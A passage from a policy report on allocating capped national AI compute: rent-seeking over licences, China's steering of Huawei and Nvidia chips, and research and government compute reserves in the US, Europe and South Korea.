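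total spending = *V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*

Two equal competitors together spend half the value of the prize, three spend two-thirds and ten spend 90 percent. Unequal competitors spend less, because the weaker one sees little point in trying. If one lab values a licence at $6 billion and its only rival values it at $2 billion, they spend $1.5 billion in total.

The amount wasted also depends on what the money buys. A bribe moves money from a company to an official without using up resources, but Krueger argues that bribes make government jobs more attractive, so people may spend years getting qualifications or waiting for a post. A refinery built to win import rights is at least partly useful because it produces fuel.

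On the other hand, estimates of the rent leave out some costs. A 1988 Cato Institute article on entrepreneurship and rent-seeking in India argues that entrepreneurs turn to political opportunities when these pay better than business. If a lab's best managers spent their time on licence applications, the lab would lose other work worth more than their salaries.

A government can reduce the waste by limiting who may compete for licences, but then it appears to favour insiders. Krueger saw no easy way to avoid both problems.

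### Who would lobby for compute

If the government gave away one of the blocks that sold for $5 billion in the example country's auction, the recipient would get a $5 billion gift, spread over ten years.

If the three labs were equally matched and officials had one block to award, Tullock's formula implies that the labs would spend about $3.3 billion competing for it. Real spending would probably be much lower, since laws restrict payments to officials and more lobbying does not always help. With one-year licences, each block would be worth only $600 million, but the labs would have to compete again every year.

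Exemptions would attract many other companies. Most of the arguments that worked for oil have an equivalent in compute:

| Exception for oil | Who might ask for one for compute | Likely argument |
|---|---|---|
| Overland imports | Cloud companies with data centres in allied countries | Chips in a friendly country are not a threat |
| Petrochemical plants | Drug makers, banks and car makers | Foreign competitors have cheaper compute |
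| Island refineries | Regions that want data centres | The investment will create jobs |
| Sliding scale | Lab C and start-ups | Small companies need help to compete |
| Hardship appeals | Companies with half-built data centres | They borrowed the money before the treaty |

Some of these claims would be reasonable, such as one from a company that borrowed money for a data centre before anyone proposed a cap. But an exemption for 1 percent of the allowance, 8,000 units, would be worth $400 million to whoever received it. If everyone else gave up units in proportion to their holdings, Lab A would lose about $200 million and would have good reason to oppose the exemption. The government would then face lobbying from both sides.

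The US Tariff Commission recommended public hearings, clear rules and full publication of decisions, and advised the government to pursue other goals through other programmes. For compute, the legislature could also give an appeals board a reserve of 8,000 units a year for hardship grants, which it could not exceed. Each grant would reduce what was left for other applicants, and the board would have to publish its reasons for choosing between them. Any units left at the end of the application period could go to auction, and each grant could expire after a year unless the holder proved that the hardship continued.

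## How China's government directs computing power

China is short of compute because American export controls restrict sales of the best chips and the machines for making them, and because Chinese factories produce too few chips. No treaty limits how much compute it can have. Officials have responded to the shortage by steering factory capacity, imports, building sites and subsidies towards particular users. They mostly decide who gets these inputs, and don't assign each lab a fixed share of compute.

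The government publishes its plans for data centres, and cities announce their subsidies, but almost everything outsiders know about how chips are divided comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

| Channel | Who decides | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory capacity | Central and local governments | Reported November 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| Purchases of Nvidia chips | Central planning agency and industry ministry | Limited approvals from July 2026 | Unnamed sources, partly supported by Nvidia |
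| Chips in state-funded data centres | Central government | Reported November 2025 | Unnamed sources |
| National computing network | Central planning agency | Since 2022 | Official plans |
| Compute vouchers | City governments | Widespread by 2024 | City announcements |

### Factory capacity for Huawei

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. It depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's largest contract chipmaker, to produce them. Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025), in *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China*, reported that the government had begun to intervene in the distribution of SMIC's output to try to put Huawei first.

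According to a later Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Sugon and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. The article's sources also describe a plan to raise output of advanced chips at least fivefold within two years.

*The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, an essay from late 2024, describes an earlier dispute within the government over Huawei's role in the chip industry. The industry ministry wanted a state investment fund to lead the industry, but the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, wanted to give Huawei a free hand and appears to have won.

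Other labs can benefit from this priority only if Huawei sells or rents them its chips. Huawei also runs a cloud business and trains its own models, so it competes with some of its customers. A government would create the same conflict of interest if it gave a compute share to one supplier and expected that supplier to serve everyone else.

The intervention may have added little to Huawei's output at first. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the silicon pieces that do the calculating, from TSMC in Taiwan, in violation of US export controls. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that by March 2026 Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each, and 600,000 single-die 910B chips. Those chips needed about 2.4 million dies, so the TSMC stock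 could in principle have supplied them all. SMIC did make some of the dies, and its capacity matters more as the TSMC stock runs out.

### Approvals for Nvidia chips

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip that calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Beijing then held its own companies back from buying it. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief financial officer said that the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China and that she did not know whether Beijing would allow any imports.

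The limits began to ease in July. Officials told Alibaba, TikTok's owner ByteDance and the AI lab DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they needed and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The total might be less than 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) notes that companies had asked for more than twice as many. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that they also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

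That last condition could reward the companies that have done least to use domestic hardware, because a lab that has adapted its software to Huawei's chips has a weaker case for getting Nvidia's. Officials could avoid this by basing approvals on the work a lab plans to do, but they would then have to judge which work deserved the better chips.

By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, and regulators suggested Hong Kong. But Hong Kong lacks the data-centre space and may lack the electricity, according to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. The same article says that purchases need approval from the National Development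 and Reform Commission and that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly intended for Chinese customers.

In September the industry ministry asked companies including ByteDance and Alibaba how many RTX PRO 5500s, an Nvidia chip for professional desktop computers, they planned to buy. It told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report. But when asked to comment, an Nvidia spokesperson complained of China's "own limits on US imports", so the existence of the limits is much better established than the numbers.

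Companies have found ways around the shortage. Wei and colleagues report that some labs smuggled Nvidia chips. Companies also trained models through overseas subsidiaries or bought second-hand chips from grey-market brokers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options*. Others rent chips legally. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi estimate that China's largest technology companies rent hundreds of thousands of chips from Western clouds.

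A compute treaty would need a rule for these rentals. If each chip counted only toward the allowance of the country where it was located, a Chinese lab could use part of another country's allowance by renting chips there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for a scheme that would make suppliers identify their customers, which would at least reveal who was using the chips.

### The ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres

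*China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites a November 2025 Reuters report that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. This rule requires much less judgement than the Nvidia approvals, because an inspector has to check only who paid for the building and who made the chips.

Huawei and its domestic rivals gain guaranteed customers, who get slower chips and less reliable software. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

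The ban may also have worsened the shortage. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* suggests that it pushed more buyers towards domestic chips when SMIC could not make enough. The ban could have left more Nvidia chips for private labs, but that benefit was small while Beijing also restricted private purchases.

Almost a year later, in September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it still could not meet demand at home, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

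### The national computing network

The "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, launched in February 2022, moves data-centre construction from crowded eastern cities to inland regions with cheaper land and power. The NDRC and other central agencies choose the hubs, and local governments, state telecom carriers and private companies build there. The wider aim is a national network in which a user in Shanghai can run work on a machine in Inner Mongolia.

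China's official targets are for total computing capacity. Hanso (2025) gives the target for 2025 as 300 exaflops, or 300 billion billion operations a second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official count of 788 exaflops by June 2025. The target assumed 32-bit precision, while the later count used 16-bit, at which chips perform much faster, so China had not necessarily beaten its target by that much. At 16-bit precision, 788 exaflops is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, which is coincidentally the same as the example country's allowance.

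The programme has been better at producing buildings than at filling them with AI chips. Everlyn and colleagues find high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They trace this partly to the industry's history of building for many small tenants, whereas AI companies want large, power-dense sites. Vacancy varies by location. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* cites a reported rack occupancy of about 76 percent in one Inner Mongolian development zone. Occupied racks may hold idle chips, so occupancy can overstate how much compute people are using.

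State carriers own about a third of China's data-centre capacity, and planners influence where capacity goes. But state ownership does not determine who uses the data centres. ByteDance, a private company, occupies about a fifth of the national total and rents nearly all of that share.

The central government may soon play a larger part. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a data-centre network that would use 80 percent Chinese chips, with a target date of 2028. Chip output could limit the plan. China trails the United States by much more in chips than in data-centre capacity, where it already has about 24 gigawatts to America's 56.

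### City compute vouchers

City governments give smaller users vouchers that cover part of the bill at approved data centres. The data centre deducts the voucher from its price and claims the money from the city. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that at least 17 cities, including Shanghai, had promised vouchers, typically worth between $140,000 and $280,000.

A $200,000 voucher would rent about 12 H100-equivalents for a year at the example country's price of $16,000 each. That could help a laboratory adapt an existing model, but would not let it compete with a frontier lab.

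Vouchers work best where data centres have spare chips, because the subsidy brings idle machines into use. If every suitable chip is busy, vouchers mostly raise prices and move compute from users without a voucher to users with one. A government under a binding cap would therefore need to reserve some compute as well as money. South Korea does this by offering researchers and companies time on state-bought GPUs.

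A city's announced budget for computing vouchers is a poor measure of how much start-ups use them. Start-ups usually have to pay part of the bill, and an approved data centre may not have the chips they need. Cities could provide a better measure by publishing the number of chip-hours that voucher holders used.

### Huawei chips and Chinese sites in late 2026

Huawei's chips now serve large numbers of real users. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives the company's figures for the Ascend 950DT. With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the typical wait for the first token of an answer was 0.28 seconds, and the model then generated about 138 tokens a second.

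These are good speeds for long prompts, although DeepSeek could reuse earlier calculations for 97 percent of the input. The company put revenue at about 118 yuan ($17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices.

The evidence on training is weaker. The delivery company Meituan says it used 50,000 Chinese chips to train a model with a trillion parameters, its adjustable numbers. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the private lab Z.ai had finished a huge data center that uses only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it.

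Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is easier to check. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and from that how many chips would fit. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two of the other large Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed that total. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which suggests that most of Z.ai's gigawatt was not yet running.

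The amounts that Chinese officials have been rationing look different beside the largest American site:

| Site or group of chips | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| H200s received by ByteDance and Tencent, August 2026 | 20,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Huawei Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 |
| H200 purchases Beijing was considering, July 2026 | Under 200,000 |
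| Nvidia's reported H200 stock, August 2026 | 500,000 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,100,000 |

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. They estimate that it will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's output.

### Protected supply chain or misdirected chips

The case for Beijing's approach is that it protected an industry that might otherwise have had too few customers to improve. If every lab had bought Nvidia chips whenever it could, few would have spent months adapting their software to Huawei's. DeepSeek's work now helps others because its code is public. The policy also leaves China less exposed if Washington changes its export policy again. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* attributes much of the industry's progress to the American restrictions,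 which spurred Chinese investment. Labs that could not buy the best foreign chips had a reason to use domestic ones even without orders from Beijing.

Officials may instead have kept chips from the labs that could have used them best. Nvidia's unsold H200s would have provided about half as much compute as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026, depending on how one rates Huawei's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029, but three million is a hypothetical figure, far above Nvidia's reported stock.

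Wei and colleagues report that DeepSeek postponed the release of an important model in 2025 because it lacked chips. The delay came before Washington allowed H200 sales, so Beijing's later limits on those chips cannot explain it. Export controls and low factory output are more likely causes. Stronger evidence that Beijing misdirected computing power is that it relaxed its own limits in July 2026. Analysts quoted by Feng saw this as a temporary way to ease the shortage of training chips, which suggests that officials had come to think the limits were doing too much harm.

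Both readings can be right over different periods. Labs are short of compute now, while the benefit depends on whether Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough in the 2030s. A compute treaty would weaken the case for protecting domestic chipmakers, because extra domestic chips would not raise the national allowance and could only replace foreign ones. A government might still want domestic chips for security, but it could no longer justify today's shortage by promising more compute later.

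China's private labs have remained strong throughout. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, and Everlyn and colleagues place Chinese developers at the global frontier of model development. But these companies could rent chips abroad, buy through brokers or wait for more factories to open. A treaty that capped compute in every major country would close most of those routes, leaving a lab that officials turned down with far fewer ways to get compute.

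## Compute reserved for research and smaller firms

Universities and start-ups can rarely outbid a frontier lab or match its lobbying, so some governments reserve part of their computing power for these users. For more than twenty years, the US Department of Energy has used expert review to award supercomputer time. In early 2026, South Korea began dividing a national stock of AI chips among universities, companies and government projects.

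### Why reserve compute for research

A company keeps only part of the benefit from its discoveries, because other people learn from them. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) estimated that American companies' research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it. University researchers publish most of what they find and usually keep even less of the benefit, so their bids in an auction would fall further short of what the work is worth.

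The same study found that smaller companies' research had lower returns to society because those companies worked more in technical niches. A reserve for start-ups therefore needs a different justification, mainly that it gives established labs more competition.

Outside researchers can also check what labs report about their own models, which is useful because a lab has little reason to publish a finding that would hurt sales. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. An independent team with enough compute can repeat a lab's safety tests, or train small models with a suspected flaw and study how it develops. But the team also needs access to the lab's model, which the lab can refuse unless the weights are open for anyone to download.

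The government could give researchers money to rent chips instead. In the example country, $640 million a year would rent 40,000 units at $16,000 each. If the price rose to $20,000, the same grant would rent only 32,000, while a reserve would still have 40,000. With a grant, though, a team that needs less compute can spend the rest of the money on staff.

### How INCITE awards supercomputer time

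INCITE is the Department of Energy's main programme for giving scientists time on its largest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory. It awards time in node-hours. A node is a group of processors that works as one computer within the larger machine, and a node-hour is an hour's use of one node. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, a million node-hours on Frontier provide about as much computing as 180 H100-equivalents could in a year.

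INCITE accepted proposals for 2027 from 8 April to 15 June 2026. Researchers from any country could apply, including those at companies. Most awards would be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, and applicants had to show that a smaller machine could not do the work. Teams can prepare by asking the centres' directors for a little computing time to test their software, according to OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027* (2026).

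Staff at the two centres check whether each project's software is ready for the machine, because a program that runs at a tenth of the possible speed would waste most of its award. Separately, panels of scientists judge each proposal on the importance of its question, its method, its team and the amount of time it requests, and rate it excellent, very good, good or poor. INCITE (2026) reserves the top rating for teams of the "top experts in this field", which favours people already well known. To offset this, the programme sets aside 10 percent of its time for researchers who finished their doctorates within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project.

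The panels only advise, and a committee of INCITE and centre managers makes the awards, mainly on potential impact. Winners sign a user agreement, get help from specialist staff and report on their progress during the year. Those with multi-year awards must show each year that they have met their milestones. Companies that want to keep their results private must pay the full cost of the machine time.

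For 2026, the committee received 143 proposals and supported 75 projects, according to OLCF (2026). Applicants asked for more than 141 million node-hours on Frontier, Aurora and a smaller machine, Polaris. The three machines have about 21,000 nodes, so INCITE's 60 percent of the time would be about 110 million node-hours if they never stopped for maintenance. Requests therefore exceeded supply by at least a quarter. Two companies were among the winners. Qubit Pharmaceuticals received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora, and the fusion company Type One Energy received 1.1 million on Frontier.

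Two other programmes divide most of the remaining time:

| Programme | Approximate share of time | Who chooses | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 60 percent | Committee of managers, after peer review | Very large scientific projects |
| ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) | 20 percent | Department of Energy, after peer review | High-risk work on the department's priorities |
| Directors' discretion | 20 percent | Directors of the centres | Tests, small projects and urgent work |

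ALCC also takes back some of projects' unused hours, which other projects can then use before the year ends. For the current award year, it set the dates for this as 1 November 2026 and 1 March 2027, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

INCITE's yearly schedule would be too slow for much AI research. A researcher who wanted to study a model released in July 2026 would have missed the deadline and could not start until January 2028. A compute reserve would need something like the directors' discretionary time for such requests. Limiting discretionary time to a fifth of the total lets officials respond quickly without letting them control every allocation.

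### Whether reviewers agree and awards help

Most evidence on peer review comes from research grants, particularly in medicine. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two scores for the same proposal were no closer, on average, than two scores for different proposals. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the study could not test whether reviewers can recognise a bad proposal.

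Review panels can predict to some extent which proposals will succeed. Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 funded NIH grants in *Big Names or Big Ideas*. Projects whose proposals scored one standard deviation worse later produced 7 percent fewer publications and 15 percent fewer citations. Small differences in score therefore mean little.

Awards may also raise output less than winners' achievements suggest, because good researchers often succeed without them. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared NIH applicants just above and just below the cutoff for funding. A grant of about $1.7 million led to roughly one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent. One likely reason is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. Under a binding cap, rejected applicants would have fewer other sources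 of compute, so an award might make a larger difference.

Evidence on whether computing capacity improves research is mixed. In *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output*, Apon and colleagues (2015) found that universities with their own supercomputers produced research more efficiently in chemistry, physics, civil engineering and evolutionary biology, but found no such gain in computer science or economics. Their data predate the boom in large AI models, which has made computer science much more dependent on compute.

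Applying also takes time away from research. Herbert and colleagues (2013) estimated in *On the Time Spent Preparing Grant Proposals* that Australian scientists spent 550 working years on 3,727 applications to a single funding round, only about a fifth of which succeeded. A government could shorten this work by using short applications for small awards. It could also choose by lottery between proposals that reviewers cannot reliably separate, as the Swiss National Science Foundation has done since 2021.

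### The American and European AI programmes

The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to give researchers compute, data and software for AI. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the full programme over six years. The pilot relied on existing government computers and donations, including $30 million of technology from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. Donations let the pilot start quickly, but companies can stop giving, and researchers who depend on a company's credits may hesitate to criticise it. Reserving compute for researchers by law would avoid both problems.

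EuroHPC, a partnership that includes the European Union and most European countries, buys supercomputers. It allocates half the time on LUMI, a machine in Finland, and the countries that helped pay for LUMI share the rest. EuroHPC handles requests from AI start-ups and small companies for up to 50,000 GPU-hours quickly, in order of arrival, and sends their larger requests to expert reviewers. That limit equals about six GPUs running for a year, so a full review of a request within it would hardly be worth the effort.

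### How South Korea divides its AI chips

South Korea faces the closest equivalent to the choice a country with a national compute allowance would face, because one ministry divides a single stock of chips among universities, companies and other ministries. In 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT committed about 1.46 trillion won ($1 billion) to buying 13,000 Nvidia chips, according to the *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). Three cloud companies run the chips in their data centres, using about a fifth for their own business and leaving 10,456 for public programmes.

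The first open call offered 2,296 H200s and 2,040 of the faster B200s. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs* sets out the rules. A project could request between 16 and 256 H200s, or between 16 and 128 B200s, for up to a year. Experts judged each project on its likely effect on technology and society, its contribution to the AI industry and the applicant's ability to carry it out. Large requests also required an interview. Universities and research institutes paid nothing, while companies paid about 5 to 10 percent of the market price. Companies led by young people got a further 50 percent off, and companies outside the capital region received extra points.

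The ministry received 514 applications for 13,712 GPUs, according to DigitalToday. It approved 159 of them and awarded 4,224 GPUs: 2,624 to universities, 1,288 to companies and 312 to research institutes. Universities received 62 percent of the GPUs only because they had requested the most. They were awarded 31 percent of what they requested, as were companies and institutes combined. The average award was almost the same size as the average request, about 27 GPUs, so the reviewers may have mostly approved or rejected whole projects instead of reducing their requests.

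The low prices encourage companies to apply even if they expect only a modest benefit, so strong demand is poor evidence of how much compute they need. In August 2026 the ministry estimated that renting about 1,000 GPUs for six months would cost 40 billion won, as 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. At that rate, a company with 128 B200s would get computing worth about 10 billion won a year and pay at most a tenth of it, a subsidy of more than $6 million.

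The second call, in March, offered more than 2,000 chips, all for companies with short-term needs. According to DigitalToday, the ministry also sought at least 1,060 rented GPUs for companies and 960 for academic researchers. Companies could rent a single GPU under this scheme, whereas the first round had a minimum of 16. The ministry also planned to extend its regional preference to universities and institutes, and to stop a few institutions from winning most of the awards. Researchers can use these chips from anywhere, so the regional preference helps spread the AI industry around the country but doesn't improve the choice of projects.

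Government projects had a separate reserve of about 3,000 GPUs. DigitalToday reports that 28 ministries proposed 121 projects, and that science ministers approved 52 after expert review. The largest award it lists was 304 B200s for self-driving cars. A weather forecasting model received 128, and a project on Arctic shipping routes received 64. If a project starts late, the ministry lends that project's chips to other users for short jobs.

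In June 2026 the ministry selected cloud companies for a second purchase, of 9,704 newer chips. DigitalToday reports that 6,376 of these will go to public programmes. The cloud companies' share is about a third, up from a fifth in the first purchase. Together, the two purchases give the ministry 16,832 GPUs to allocate in 2027.

### Idle chips and the rule for taking them back

Only 51.8 percent of the South Korean government's 10,104 allocated GPUs were in use in September 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cites the news agency Newsis. A ministry official said around the same time that users had received practically all the government's chips. Both statements can be true because a project can hold chips it is not running.

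The separate rental scheme had a similar problem. 남 and 한 (2026) report in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* that 350 of the 478 GPUs allocated in 2026 ran at less than 50 percent of capacity, according to data the ministry gave to a member of parliament. The ministry replied that use varies with the stage of a project, but did not explain how it had calculated the figures.

A shortage of skilled staff may be part of the reason. 남 and 한 cite a 2023 survey in which 2,354 South Korean AI companies rated the shortage of AI staff at 4.25 out of 5 as a business problem and the shortage of compute at 3.62. Demand for compute has grown since then, but a small company still needs engineers who can spread a job across many chips. INCITE deals with this by assigning specialist staff to each project.

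For 2027, South Korea plans to favour applicants that already have training data and staff. A project that uses 20 percent or less of its GPU capacity for its first two months will have to submit a plan for using more. If use stays low, the ministry can reclaim the chips after a hearing, according to 최 (2026), in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*. A project running at 25 percent would keep all its chips. A higher threshold would catch more waste but encourage projects to run more pointless computation to stay above it. The ministry could instead let projects return chips for a few weeks without losing their place.

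### The contest for national AI models

South Korea also uses an elimination contest to decide which companies get compute for building general-purpose AI models. The government launched it in June 2025 and chose five teams that August. It planned to drop one team about every six months, give the remaining teams more resources and finish with two winners.

Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) report in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that the game company NC's AI unit finished last in the first elimination round, in January 2026. The government also disqualified Naver Cloud because its model used image and sound components from the Chinese company Alibaba, although the rules on foreign components had been unclear when the teams built their models. This left one team too few, so the government held an extra selection and added Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 people.

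Motif lost its place in August despite having the best benchmark results. The scores, from 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, were:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

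The user tests decided the result, since Motif would have come second and LG last on benchmarks and expert scores alone. The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Kan and colleagues report that the users knew which company had made each model, so LG and SK Telecom may have benefited from being famous. But a model can do well on benchmarks and still be awkward to use, and the ministry had said in advance that practical use would count.

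Motif also objected to the scoring formula. It had scored 47 on an international index of AI ability and LG had scored 31, but the index counted for only 25 points, so the 16-point lead shrank to about four (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry replied that the teams had agreed to the criteria. It first named only the winners, then published every team's scores nine days later, after Motif complained. Blind tests and immediate publication would have taken little effort and made the result easier to defend.

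Each surviving team won the use of 1,000 B200s, 한 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입*. Concentrating chips this way helps winners train larger models, but a mistaken elimination takes compute away from a promising team. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif had access to only 768 B200s and spent about $15 million on compute for its model, including experiments. Motif's success suggests that officials should be cautious about treating size as a sign of ability.

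The ministry planned to choose the two winners in early 2027 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*). By September, however, it was reviewing the contest's design and considering a separate company to build a more advanced model. The science minister said that the third round would go ahead (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The teams had committed staff and money to the contest, but its prize might now matter less.

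A company can also receive compute from more than one South Korean programme. SK Telecom leads both a surviving team in the contest and one of three groups that will receive 512 B200s for a public AI service (Telecompaper's *SKT, KT, Kakao consortia selected for national 'AI for All' project*). Both awards may be justified, but a holding cap would have to count them together.

### Research and small-company reserves under a cap

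South Korea can buy more chips when demand grows, but under a cap a research reserve must come out of other users' shares. In the example country, reserving 40,000 units would cost those users $240 million a year in scarcity rent. If half the reserve sat idle, $120 million worth of allowance would be wasted while labs had usable chips switched off. Unused units should therefore return to the general pool during the year, much as EPA did with unclaimed inhaler allowances.

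Peer review panels can rank projects within a reserve, but they cannot determine how large it should be, because they never compare a physics project with an AI lab's next model. The quality of the proposals that just miss out would be a better guide to its size than the number of requests, since applicants ask for more when compute is free. The reserve may be too small if panels rate many of those proposals excellent, and it is probably too large if weak proposals are being accepted.

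Even a generous reserve would not let universities keep up with frontier labs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025. At the pace that Scher and colleagues assume, the same training run would occupy all 40,000 units for almost five months and halt every other research project. The reserve could instead support more than twenty teams with as much compute each as Motif. This would allow serious work on smaller models, but researchers would still need access to the labs' systems to study the most advanced ones.

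INCITE requires companies to pay the full cost of private work. Under a cap, this rule would also be too generous, because a company that paid only the cost would keep the scarcity rent of $6,000 a unit. If it paid 5 to 10 percent of the $16,000 market price, as in South Korea, it would gain at least $14,400 a unit. Lab A would then have a strong reason to sponsor a professor or back a start-up that could apply on its behalf.

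The government could charge the market price for compute used in research that a company wants to keep private. For free compute, it could require applicants to disclose their funders and publish their results, with exceptions for dangerous findings. It would also need to check who controls the resulting models, because a researcher could publish a paper and quietly give the trained model to a lab.

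Resale is easier to prevent if researchers receive time on shared machines instead of permits to run their own. Operators can see what is running and compare it with the approved proposal, and treaty inspectors have fewer sites to visit. But researchers who study the government's use of AI would then depend on the government for compute. Outside panels and a right of appeal would give them some protection.

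Small companies should leave the reserve gradually as they grow. If only companies with fewer than 1,000 units could use it, a company with 900 might avoid expanding or move new work into a second company. For example, a company could instead keep its reserved units for two years after passing the threshold, paying a rising fraction of the market price for them.

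## Compute reserved for defence and other government work

A government that divides an allowance also needs compute itself, for work such as weather forecasting and missile defence. It can fix a reserve in advance, as the example country did when it set aside 80,000 units. It can give its own orders priority over other customers' orders. Or it can give agencies a budget and let them buy compute as other customers do.

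The simplest method is for agencies to buy the compute they need. At the example country's price of $16,000 per unit a year, 80,000 units would cost them $1.28 billion a year, of which $480 million is scarcity rent. Taxpayers would get most of that rent back if the government had auctioned the allowance, but not if it had given the shares away.

A price also gives officials a reason to release what they don't need. Britain charges its Ministry of Defence yearly fees for radio frequencies, based on the frequencies' value to other users. The ministry has since given up frequencies that the regulator auctioned to mobile phone companies in 2018. But the government had also set a target for releasing public spectrum, so the fees may not have been the main reason.

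A budget works badly in an emergency. During a large cyberattack, an agency might need far more compute than the legislature had paid for, and labs with long leases might have none to sell.

### How the United States reserves radio spectrum

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, manages the federal government's use of American radio spectrum, and the FCC manages everyone else's. Federal agencies pay only administrative fees for their frequencies, so they save little by using fewer.

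Military users are hard to move to other frequencies because their radars, aircraft and satellites work on particular ones, and replacing the equipment can take years. NTIA estimated that it would cost $18 billion to clear one band used by the Defense Department and other agencies, according to Computerwoche's *US lawmakers question plans for spectrum sharing*. The government eventually offered about a quarter of that band in an auction that opened in 2014.

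Sharing a band avoids some of the cost of moving, but an official quoted by Computerwoche said that uncertainty put companies off. A lab would similarly worry about building a product on chips that the army could reclaim at any time.

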